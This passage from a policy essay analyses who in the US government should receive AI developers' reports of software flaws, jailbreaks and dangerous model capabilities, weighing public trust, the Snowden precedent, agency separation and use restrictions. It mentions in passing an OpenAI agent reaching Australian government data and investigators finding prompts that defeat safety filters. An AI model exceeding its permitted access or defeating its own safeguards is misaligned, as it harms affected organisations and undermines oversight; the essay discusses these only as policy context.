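Wording probably also explains some of the disagreement between surveys about companies. Half of respondents to Fathom's survey trusted technology companies to govern AI well, but only 15% of respondents to Anthropic's trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. By September 2026, after the summer's incidents, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*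 (2026). In the same poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

People can distrust the government and still want it involved. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults in a September poll held companies and the government jointly responsible for managing AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an October Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

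The poll question closest to the reporting system comes from AIPI, an advocacy group that favours regulation. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 59% supported government tests of whether new models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and 23% opposed them. The pollsters first told respondents that critics fear the government would gain too much influence over companies. They didn't mention that the agencies running the tests might want the capabilities for themselves, which might have changed some answers.

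Trust also depends on political party. FOX 26 Houston's *Less than a third of Americans have confidence in US institutions* reported a Gallup poll in which Democrats' confidence in the military had fallen by 21 points since 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar change in opinions of the government's ability to regulate AI. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, YouGov (2026) found that 64% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans thought AI companies should be able to restrict the military's use of their tools. Some of the distrust is therefore directed at the current administration, and an election could shift it from Democrats to Republicans even if the reporting system stayed the same.

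### What happened after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. The documents described the agency's collection of Americans' telephone records and of data from large American internet companies. The reaction is the best available evidence of what might happen if a leak revealed that an agency had exploited safety reports.

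Americans' opinion of the NSA's surveillance changed more than their opinion of the agency itself. In Pew polls, approval of the collection programme fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% in January 2014. But 54% of Americans had a favourable view of the NSA in October 2013, and 51% still did in January 2015. Pew started asking about the agency only after the first leaks, so these polls could have missed an early drop in its favourability.

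The share of Germans who believed that the American government respected its people's freedoms fell from 81% in 2013 to 58% in 2014, but overall opinion of the United States hardly changed in most of the countries Pew surveyed.

Studies disagree about how long the effects on behaviour lasted. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), by Sören Preibusch of Microsoft Research, found only a brief rise in interest in online privacy. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that readers visited Wikipedia articles on terrorism less often after June 2013, and that the longer-term trend also turned downward. Both could be right, since someone might avoid a few risky subjects without changing their privacy settings.

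The largest claims about business losses were forecasts. In 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that later commissioned Morning Consult's survey, predicted that American cloud computing firms could lose $22 billion to $35 billion of foreign business over three years (Lever, 2015, *Snowden revelations costly for US tech firms, study says*). In a 2015 study, it said the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion. It gave no new total because one of the study's co-writers saw "no end in sight" to the losses (Fortune, 2015). AIwire's *Study* (2015) calls ITIF a technology lobbyist, and the industry had an interest in large estimates because it wanted Congress to restrain the NSA.

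Some companies also suffered actual losses. The network equipment maker Cisco was one of the first to publicly blame the disclosures for lower sales, according to Javers (2013). The hosting company ServInt reportedly lost more than half of its foreign clients, and the German government said it would end a contract with Verizon, according to Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms*.

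It is hard to tell how much of this came from distrust. Cisco saw only "nominal" concern about the NSA in many countries. According to SecurityWeek, ITIF accused foreign governments in its study of using American surveillance as an excuse for protectionism. Those governments might have favoured local companies anyway. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3.1 billion in 2013 to $7.9 billion in 2015. It might have risen faster without the disclosures, but the industry as a whole kept growing.

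A scandal over AI reports could do more commercial damage than the 2013 surveillance disclosures did, because customers now have more alternatives. A foreign bank that stopped trusting an American developer could run an open model on its own machines, whereas in 2013 few companies could match the American cloud services. But the damage could also be smaller, because most people would find the misuse of a software flaw harder to understand than the collection of their telephone records.

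### Why honest mitigation is hard to verify

Suppose an agency receives a report of a software flaw, and the software's maker releases a patch a month later. The agency may have spent the month helping the maker, or it may have used the flaw and told the maker only on the last day. If the agency publishes nothing, the public sees the same patch in both cases.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that the agency uses reports only for mitigation, and a 30% chance that it sometimes delays repairs to exploit flaws. As long as both kinds of agency look the same from outside, the outsider's trust will stay at 70% however many flaws the agency handles.

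Now suppose the agency publishes the dates on which it received a report and told the maker. We assume that an honest agency tells the maker within a day in 90% of cases and an exploiting agency in 45%. After one prompt notification, the chance that the agency is honest becomes

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.45) ≈ 82%.

After one late notification, trust falls to about 30%. We invented the numbers, but the general point holds for other numbers too. An agency's record can build or destroy trust only if honest and dishonest agencies would leave different records. The dates in the record also have to be true, which can't be assumed, since the operators of China's vulnerability database changed the dates in theirs.

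Even an honest agency might keep the dates secret, because an adversary could learn from them how early the agency knew about a flaw. The agency then couldn't clear itself of misusing reports, although its secrecy wouldn't be proof of misuse.

Outsiders have had trouble obtaining even the general rules. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain the framework the government uses to evaluate frontier models. The government released 132 pages, which Marcus thought revealed the framework only "very partly".

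### CAISSI's independence

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, seems well suited to give the public an independent account because it is a civilian agency with no offensive mission, but it has stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models privately. Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing, and the Associated Press reported in November that it still hadn't resumed.

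CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISSI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff. On either estimate, CAISSI has few resources to check the work of an agency the size of the NSA. It also lacks stable leadership. The White House removed one director in April after four days, his replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also runs CAISSI.

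Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that its findings could be changed or toned down to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider problem. He thinks the appointments of Jay Clayton and Emil Michael present the safety of AI models as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

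Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. This argument has some merit, because CAISSI's independence hasn't brought it much influence. Transformer reports that the centre played only a minor part in the decision to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though it seems to have tested one of them days earlier. No law requires the rest of the government or the developers to listen to it.

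More influence could help CAISSI get a dangerous flaw fixed, but it wouldn't help the public find out whether another agency had used the flaw before then, unless the centre could also publish findings that embarrassed the White House. An informal arrangement makes it harder to judge whether the centre could do that, because nobody outside knows who can change a report or stop its release.

The security agencies could do the testing themselves, but the public would probably learn less. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that CAISSI was unlikely to keep sharing its findings with the public and other researchers under the agencies' control. Government also depends on industry for expertise. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security experts, respondents complained that government had "no independent capacity for evaluation".

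### What Congress can see

Secret programmes can still have overseers. The congressional intelligence committees can read classified material, so a citizen who can't check the NSA might reasonably rely on the committees to do it.

They depend on the agencies for information, however, and haven't always received it. In *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, Banco and Landay (2026) reported that intelligence sharing with Congress and across the government had slowed and at times stopped. Their Reuters report was based on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. Lawmakers and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from the Director of National Intelligence's office after American forces intervened in Iran in June 2025, and again after they captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. The team of Tulsi Gabbard, the director at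 the time, accused lawmakers of leaking.

The CIA also stopped writing joint assessments with an analytical group in Gabbard's office. Tensions have eased since she resigned in June 2026, and the CIA has resumed work on some of the assessments, but officials said problems persist.

The report is about Iran and other foreign threats, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. It matters because the same office now has a central part in the reporting system. If the office's relations with other agencies broke down again, a warning about a flaw might not reach the civilian officials who could get it fixed, even if nobody wanted to exploit the flaw. Lawmakers could also lose access during a crisis, when the temptation to use a flaw is probably strongest.

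### What other governments could expect

AI incidents can cross borders, as when one of OpenAI's agents reached Australian government data. Under an American system, the Super Intelligence Force might learn of such an incident first, and Australia might not expect American intelligence to pass the news on.

A 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, when the agencies learn of a specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. It makes exceptions, such as when a warning would endanger a source. It doesn't cover the theft of data or an unpatched flaw, so a government that wanted a warning about either would have to rely on goodwill or a separate agreement.

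Close allies could reasonably expect a warning in most cases. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand exchange intelligence with the United States and publish joint warnings about cyberattacks. Britain also needs American reports less than other countries do. Its AI Security Institute has an agreement to share research and model testing with CAISI, and Transformer points out that recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by CAISI.

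Germany is an American ally, but in October 2013 its government said it had information that American intelligence might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. German officials would have little reason to assume the NSA would always warn them about a flaw it could use to enter their networks.

Governments in this position can ask developers to report to them directly, as the EU does and Australia is considering. They would then depend less on American goodwill, but each extra recipient is another place from which a report could leak. Some of those governments also have offensive programmes. Foreign software makers could also become more careful about what they tell American companies. If the United States made developers report unpatched flaws to its security agencies, a European software maker could justify withholding full early warnings from those developers, as Microsoft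 now does with Chinese companies.

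## Which arrangements would limit the conflict?

Governments have tried to limit conflicts like this one by making different organisations responsible for fixing flaws and for exploiting them, and by restricting what officials may do with the information they receive. Separation takes decisions about reported flaws away from people who would gain from a bad decision. Restrictions on use leave those people in place but make it harder for them to misuse the information without consequences. Both arrangements protect only what developers report, since an agency that hacks can still search for flaws itself.

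### Separate organisations

Nuclear power is the standard American example. The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had to promote civilian reactors and regulate their safety. By the early 1970s even many supporters of nuclear power thought that one agency shouldn't both promote reactors and regulate them. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave research and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

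The new regulator, the NRC, took over much of the old commission's staff. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. It also found that other operators had received no clear warning after a similar valve failure at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. Moving AI reports to a civilian office would likewise achieve little if the same people ran it in the same way, or if nobody there had the job of passing warnings on.

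In 1974, Congress separated investigation from regulation in aviation by making the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent. The board had been attached to the Transportation Department, which also contains the FAA, and independence allowed it to criticise the FAA without risk. The board can investigate a crash, but the FAA has to make any rule changes afterwards, as Ortega (2025) explains in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. A similar board for AI could investigate whether an agency had made an incident worse by keeping a flaw secret, which no agency can credibly investigate about itself.

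The closest American proposal for separating attack from defence came from five advisers whom President Obama appointed after the Snowden disclosures. In December 2013 they recommended turning the NSA's defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Pentagon. They also wanted different people to lead the NSA and Cyber Command. They gave three reasons:

1. People who have found a way into a product may not want anyone to patch it.
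2. Successful spying produces intelligence that senior managers see, whereas successful defence usually produces nothing to look at.
3. Companies and outside experts didn't trust the NSA's commitment to defence, and a new organisation might regain their trust.

The point about managers matters even if nobody opposes a patch, because an agency that rewards visible success will gradually give offensive work more money and better staff. The advisers accepted that attackers and defenders learn from each other, and wanted the two agencies to keep exchanging knowledge. But their plan would have left both agencies under the defence secretary, so a dispute about a valuable flaw could still have gone to someone responsible for military operations.

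Obama kept a single leader for the NSA and Cyber Command. In 2016 the NSA did the opposite of what the advisers wanted by merging its defensive and spying branches, arguing that joint teams would work better. A law passed that December forbids the Pentagon to end the shared leadership until senior officials certify that doing so won't put Cyber Command's effectiveness at unacceptable risk, but it requires no similar assurance about defence.

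France keeps cyber defence and hacking in separate agencies. Its cyber security agency, ANSSI, dates from 2009 and belongs to a secretariat that serves the prime minister, while the foreign intelligence service and the military's cyber command do the hacking. In a 2018 review, the government defended the separation, partly because it helps companies and citizens trust ANSSI, and set up a group in which the agencies coordinate their response to attacks. A 2023 law requires software makers to tell ANSSI about significant flaws in products they supply in France, so these compulsory reports go first to a defensive agency. The separation still depends on ANSSI's discretion in the coordination group, where the other agencies can ask what it knows.

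Britain made the opposite choice in 2016, when it put its National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ. The centre's staff can use secret intelligence about attackers without asking another organisation for it, and they have a strong position in GCHQ's equities process. In 2019 the centre promised companies that it wouldn't pass details of an incident to the data protection regulator without their consent. The promise addresses companies' fear of a fine, but it doesn't restrict the rest of GCHQ.

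Germany has argued for years about how independent its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) should be. The BSI grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher office and became a separate agency in 1991. It answers to the interior ministry, which is also responsible for the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, both of which want ways into suspects' devices. In 2015 the news site netzpolitik.org published documents indicating that the BSI had helped to develop surveillance software for the police. Critics concluded that separating an agency from the intelligence services isn't enough if the same minister can give orders to both.

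The parties that formed Germany's government in 2021 promised to make the BSI more independent and have it lead a process for closing flaws as fast as possible. They also promised that the state would neither buy flaws nor keep them open. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 without carrying this out. Germany's constitutional court ruled in June 2021 that the state has a duty to protect people's computer systems. The ruling did not ban police from using unknown flaws, but they must weigh the risk of leaving a flaw open against what they expect to gain from using it. This weighing is a legal duty in Germany, whereas in the United States it is only executive policy.

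None of these countries publishes enough about the flaws it keeps secret to show whether separating defenders from offensive agencies gets more flaws fixed. The case for separation therefore rests mainly on incentives and trust. The main drawback of separation is reduced access to expertise, because few people can judge a serious flaw and many of them work for intelligence agencies. Separation also doesn't stop sharing. Britain's intelligence services, for example, got access to Mythos through the civilian AI Security Institute.

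### The 2015 information-sharing law

Congress has already restricted the use of a similar kind of report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily give the government technical signs of an attack, descriptions of software flaws and ways to defend against them. In return, companies get limits on liability, exemption from public-records requests and protection for their legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy. The information follows this route:

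1. The company removes personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat.
2. It sends the rest through a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. With a few exceptions, it must use this channel to get the liability protection. The president may open an additional channel, but not at the Pentagon or the NSA.
3. Homeland Security passes the information automatically to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Director of National Intelligence.
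4. These agencies may use it only for purposes on a list. The list includes protecting computer systems, identifying threats and flaws, preventing deaths or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes.

The agencies must also be able to audit the use of the information and punish staff who knowingly misuse it. Their inspectors general report jointly to Congress every two years.

Under this law, a civilian department is the first recipient, but the NSA can have the information almost immediately because it is part of the Defense Department. The main limit on how the NSA uses the information is therefore the law's list of permitted purposes. Espionage and military attack aren't on the list, but the law doesn't explicitly ban offensive use, and "protecting" a system can be interpreted broadly. A clear ban would prevent an official from arguing that breaking into a foreign server protects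 the American networks that someone is attacking from it.

The law would also cover only some AI reports. Its definitions include software flaws and methods of exploiting them, so it would cover a zero-day that a model had found. It might not cover a jailbreak, which makes a model do something its developer forbade, because the definitions concern controls that protect computer systems and the information on them. It would probably not cover a score on a test of hacking skill, because the score describes neither a threat nor a flaw in any system.

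Companies can't be sure that the law will last, either. It expired on 30 September 2025, and on 12 November Congress revived it only until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). President Trump signed the next renewal on 3 February, and it applied retroactively to the original expiry (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A further stopgap extended the law to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

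Congress was considering a longer renewal but had not passed one. The House of Representatives had passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In July, a vote to begin debate on the Senate's version had failed by 50 votes to 46. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep the extension, arguing that sharing information quickly depends on legal certainty. If the law lapses again, information shared beforehand keeps its protection, including the limits on use, but a developer would have no assurance that a new report would be protected.

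A later Congress can also remove a restriction on purpose. American law normally forbids the Census Bureau to give other agencies information about individuals, but the Second War Powers Act of 1942 suspended that protection. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson later found that in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington. Congress restored confidentiality after the war. It could likewise lift a restriction on the use of AI reports during an emergency, when agencies would most want to use the flaws described in them.

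### Smaller safeguards

Several other rules could support a use restriction. Each deals with a different kind of misuse, and they differ in what they cost.

| Rule | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the developer's name | Retaliation, or pressure to supply a model | Use of the flaw, which works just as well without the name | Harder to ask follow-up questions |
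| Access logs | Secret reading by officials who don't need the report | What a legitimate reader does afterwards | Staff to check the logs |
| Deadlines for mitigation | Keeping a flaw indefinitely | Use before the deadline | A forced early release may help criminals |
| Independent audit | False dates and false reasons for delay | Gaps where auditors lack access or independence | Clearances and time |
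| Reports to legislators | A long pattern of withholding | Individual cases, until after the harm | Small |

NASA protects pilots who report to it by removing their names, but for AI reports, removing technical detail would help more. An official deciding how urgent a patch is needs to know the affected product and the likely damage, but seldom needs working attack code.

When the FBI searched messages intercepted under foreign surveillance law, changing the software's default probably prevented more misuse than checking the logs afterwards. The logs let officials count improper searches, and a court opinion released in 2023 described about 278,000 of them. By then, the FBI had changed its software so that staff had to choose deliberately to search this collection. Searches for Americans' information fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the following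 year. The new default explains only part of the fall, because a few huge searches in cyber investigations had inflated the earlier figure.

A log can't show whether an agency attacked somebody with a flaw it had read about. The agency can tell an auditor that it had already found the flaw itself, which may be true. It could settle such disputes by giving the auditor, before it reads any reports, a cryptographic fingerprint of a file describing each flaw it holds. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the flaw, but the agency could later prove that it had the flaw on that date by producing the matching file. If the agency used a reported flaw and had no earlier fingerprint for it, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the flaw came from the report.

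Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Makers fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that the team reported under this rule from 2019 to 2021, and the average time to fix one fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years. The deadline wasn't necessarily the cause, but makers evidently can work with one. A much shorter deadline would be reasonable for a receiving agency, because it only has to tell the maker about the flaw, not fix it.

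An auditor of AI reports would need its own right to see the files and protection from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it with too few members to issue official reports. Reports to Congress would be a second check, although Congress has at times lost access to intelligence.

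### An equities board for AI

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process has two gaps that matter for AI reports. It doesn't cover capabilities, and it leaves out flaws that the software's maker already knows about. A new board could close both with rules like these:

1. Every flaw, jailbreak or dangerous capability that a developer reports comes under the board's authority, even if the maker already knows about it.
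2. Mitigation starts as soon as the report arrives and needs no vote.
3. An agency that wants a delay must apply in writing, explain who could suffer from it and win two-thirds of the votes.
4. A delay ends after 14 days unless the board votes again.
5. A civilian official runs the secretariat, and agencies that conduct attacks hold fewer than a third of the seats.
6. The board publishes the number of delays it grants and refuses each year.

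Under these rules, a flaw is repaired unless somebody decides otherwise, whereas under the existing process it stays secret until somebody decides to disclose it. The office that receives the reports would also register each one, giving the new board a complete list of its cases, which the existing board lacks.

The presumption can correct for a biased estimate of harm. At RAND's rate of rediscovery, an agency that counts only half of an expected harm of 11.4 units keeps a flaw worth 10. If the rules allow secrecy only when the benefit is more than twice the estimated harm, the flaw gets fixed, because its benefit of 10 is less than the required 11.4. The rule would also make an agency that counts the full harm give up flaws worth between 11.4 and 22.8 units, even though keeping them would do more good than harm. People who think American intelligence agencies already count the harm fairly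 have good reason to object to the rule.

When a report concerns a dangerous capability, the board would also have to choose the remedy, and an agency that wanted the capability might prefer a filter to retraining. The board should hear from the safety experts before it hears from any official who wants to buy the model. The agency could still ask to buy the model once the board had decided how to protect the public.

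Nobody seems to have published a full design for such a board. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a policy memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), comes closest. It lists the Vulnerabilities Equities Process among the existing parts of a warning system, but only as an example of agencies sharing information. It doesn't propose a vote on whether an agency may exploit what a developer reports.

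### Published proposals for AI reporting

The memo summarises a plan called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability could serve either attack or defence. The plan draws on how researchers report software flaws. *Finders*, such as developers and outside testers, discover a dangerous capability. A *coordinator* receives and sorts their reports, and *defenders*, including agencies and companies, act on them. The plan is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

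In the memo, Kraprayoon and colleagues propose making the coordinator an office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. The office would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They chose the bureau because it was already receiving such reports under President Biden's executive order on AI. They warned that a new administration might end that reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed much of the reason for choosing the bureau.

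The bureau doesn't hack anybody, so in that respect it would be a better first recipient than the NSA, but it has a different conflict. A report that a model is unusually good at hacking could lead the bureau to restrict sales of the model abroad, as the government did with Mythos, so developers might hesitate to send it their most alarming results. According to the memo, companies might worry less about reporting to another possible recipient, the AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI), because it isn't a regulator.

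The longer version of the plan requires an impartial coordinator but leaves the choice open. Congress or the president would assign a group of agencies to each type of danger. CISA would lead the group on hacking, which would include offices from the departments of Energy and the Treasury but not the NSA or Cyber Command. A Pentagon agency would be in the groups on chemical and biological weapons, where its laboratories could help check reports.

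Neither version bans offensive use. The longer one comes close by suggesting that the government could credibly signal to other countries that it won't turn a capability into a weapon. Both versions also mention written agreements between developers and agencies. In the memo, these could keep reports confidential and out of antitrust cases, and the longer version adds that agencies would use the information only as the agreement specifies. A developer could ask for a ban on offensive use in such an agreement, though a small company that depended on government contracts might not dare to ask.

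Ortega, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes a reporting rule based on incidents instead. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose a serious threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. For example, a developer that had claimed its safeguards resisted jailbreaks would have to report a criminal's successful jailbreak, even if the police had stopped the crime.

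Ortega says only that the recipient would be "a government agency". Which agency it is matters because it could demand records of the model's inputs and outputs, access to the model and some access to its internal workings. In his example, investigators use this access to find new prompts that defeat a safety filter, and then require developers to test their models against them. A civilian safety agency would need those prompts to strengthen the filter, but the NSA could use them against any foreign organisation that relied on that filter.

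He calls the power to investigate an "intelligence-gathering" authority but sets no limits on what the agency may do with the results. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of the proposal, contains none either. The agencies he takes as models include the NRC, the FAA and the National Institutes of Health, none of which conducts espionage or warfare. His comparisons therefore support a civilian recipient better than a military one. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype in July 2026.

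*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that government recipients should have the technical skill to understand a report, the authority to act on it, enough security to prevent its misuse, and enough independence to respond impartially. An agency with an offensive mission could easily meet the first three conditions, but it would struggle to respond impartially whenever a report described something it wanted to use.

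Kolt and colleagues name several possible American recipients, including the AI Safety Institute, the export control bureau and the National Security Council, and suggest that different bodies could receive different information. They would also send reports of risks to other developers and to independent experts. This has an advantage they don't discuss, which is that an agency can't quietly keep a flaw for its own use if a dozen outsiders have the same report and can ask why nobody has fixed it. But sharing the report more widely also makes it easier to steal, because more places hold a copy.

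*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes relying less on written reports by having the AI Safety Institute or CISA regularly interview developers' staff and by placing government auditors inside the companies. An auditor who saw a flaw on the day a model found it could later confirm when the government had learned of it, but would also see far more than any report contains. None of the paper's ten recommendations limits offensive use, so it would matter a great deal which agency employed the auditors.

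### One report, two designs

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model. The model finds a flaw in a free software library that many firewalls depend on, and writes a working attack. It also breaks into 12 of 20 practice networks. The testers discover a jailbreak that works on the public version of an older model. The developer writes to the library's only maintainer, who doesn't answer. The developer then sends all these findings to the government and asks for help. This time the agency has a real choice, because no company is already preparing a patch.

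| Stage | Defence-led intake | Civilian intake with restricted sharing |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | A Pentagon office receives the whole report and sends it to the NSA | A civilian office receives the whole report and locks the attack code away |
| First day | NSA analysts check whether foreign spies are using the flaw, and what it would be worth to the NSA | Staff check the library against a list of products under attack that the NSA supplies, and CISA looks for engineers to write a patch |
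| First week | Officials decide whether to arrange a repair or ask for a delay; buyers may ask the developer for the new model | CISA warns firewall makers; the developer blocks the jailbreak and other developers test for it |
| Later | Outsiders learn of the flaw when the agency chooses | An auditor compares the dates; the NSA may ask to buy the model |

If the civilian office asked the NSA whether anybody is exploiting the library, the question would hint at the flaw, and an agency with a powerful model might then find it in an afternoon. It is safer for the NSA to regularly send the office a list of products that foreign hackers are attacking, so that civilian staff can check for the library themselves. The NSA may resist this because it would have to trust them with some of its secrets.

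The defence-led design is faster when spies are already using the flaw, but the civilian design avoids the risk that the agency keeps the flaw for its own use. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that attackers who have the flaw break into 10 organisations a day, that there is a 10% chance they already have it, and that the civilian office takes one day longer to connect the report with the attacks. The extra day then leads to one more break-in on average (10% of 10).

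If the defence-led agency kept an unexploited flaw for 60 days and the yearly chance of rediscovery were 15%, the chance of rediscovery in that time would be about 2.6%. Attackers who found the flaw would have it for 30 days on average and break into 300 organisations. The expected number of break-ins would be about seven (90% × 2.6% × 300). The civilian design is therefore better if the chance that the agency would keep the flaw is more than about one in seven. At RAND's lower yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7%, that chance would have to be nearly 40%.

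The result depends heavily on how quickly the civilian office works. If it took a week longer rather than a day longer, the delay would allow seven break-ins, and the defence-led design would do about as well even if the agency always kept the flaw. CAISSI might well be that slow, given its small budget and unstable leadership. The calculation also leaves out the value of the intelligence that the NSA would collect during the 60 days, which the NSA's supporters would consider the main reason for keeping the flaw.

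The other parts of the report are less urgent. The jailbreak should go to the developers who can block it, and the NSA doesn't need the exact prompt for defense unless its own systems use an affected model. The result on the practice networks means defenders should expect better attacks, so the civilian office could give the NSA a summary on the first day and withhold the developer's name until the public safeguards were ready, though the NSA could probably guess it.

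If the report had described help with a nerve agent instead, the civilian office would have to send the technical details to a classified laboratory almost at once, because it couldn't judge them alone. An Energy Department laboratory could assess them under the same use restriction. The Pentagon's chemical defence experts might also need the details for work on detectors and treatments, and the restriction would have to allow that while forbidding any use in a weapon.
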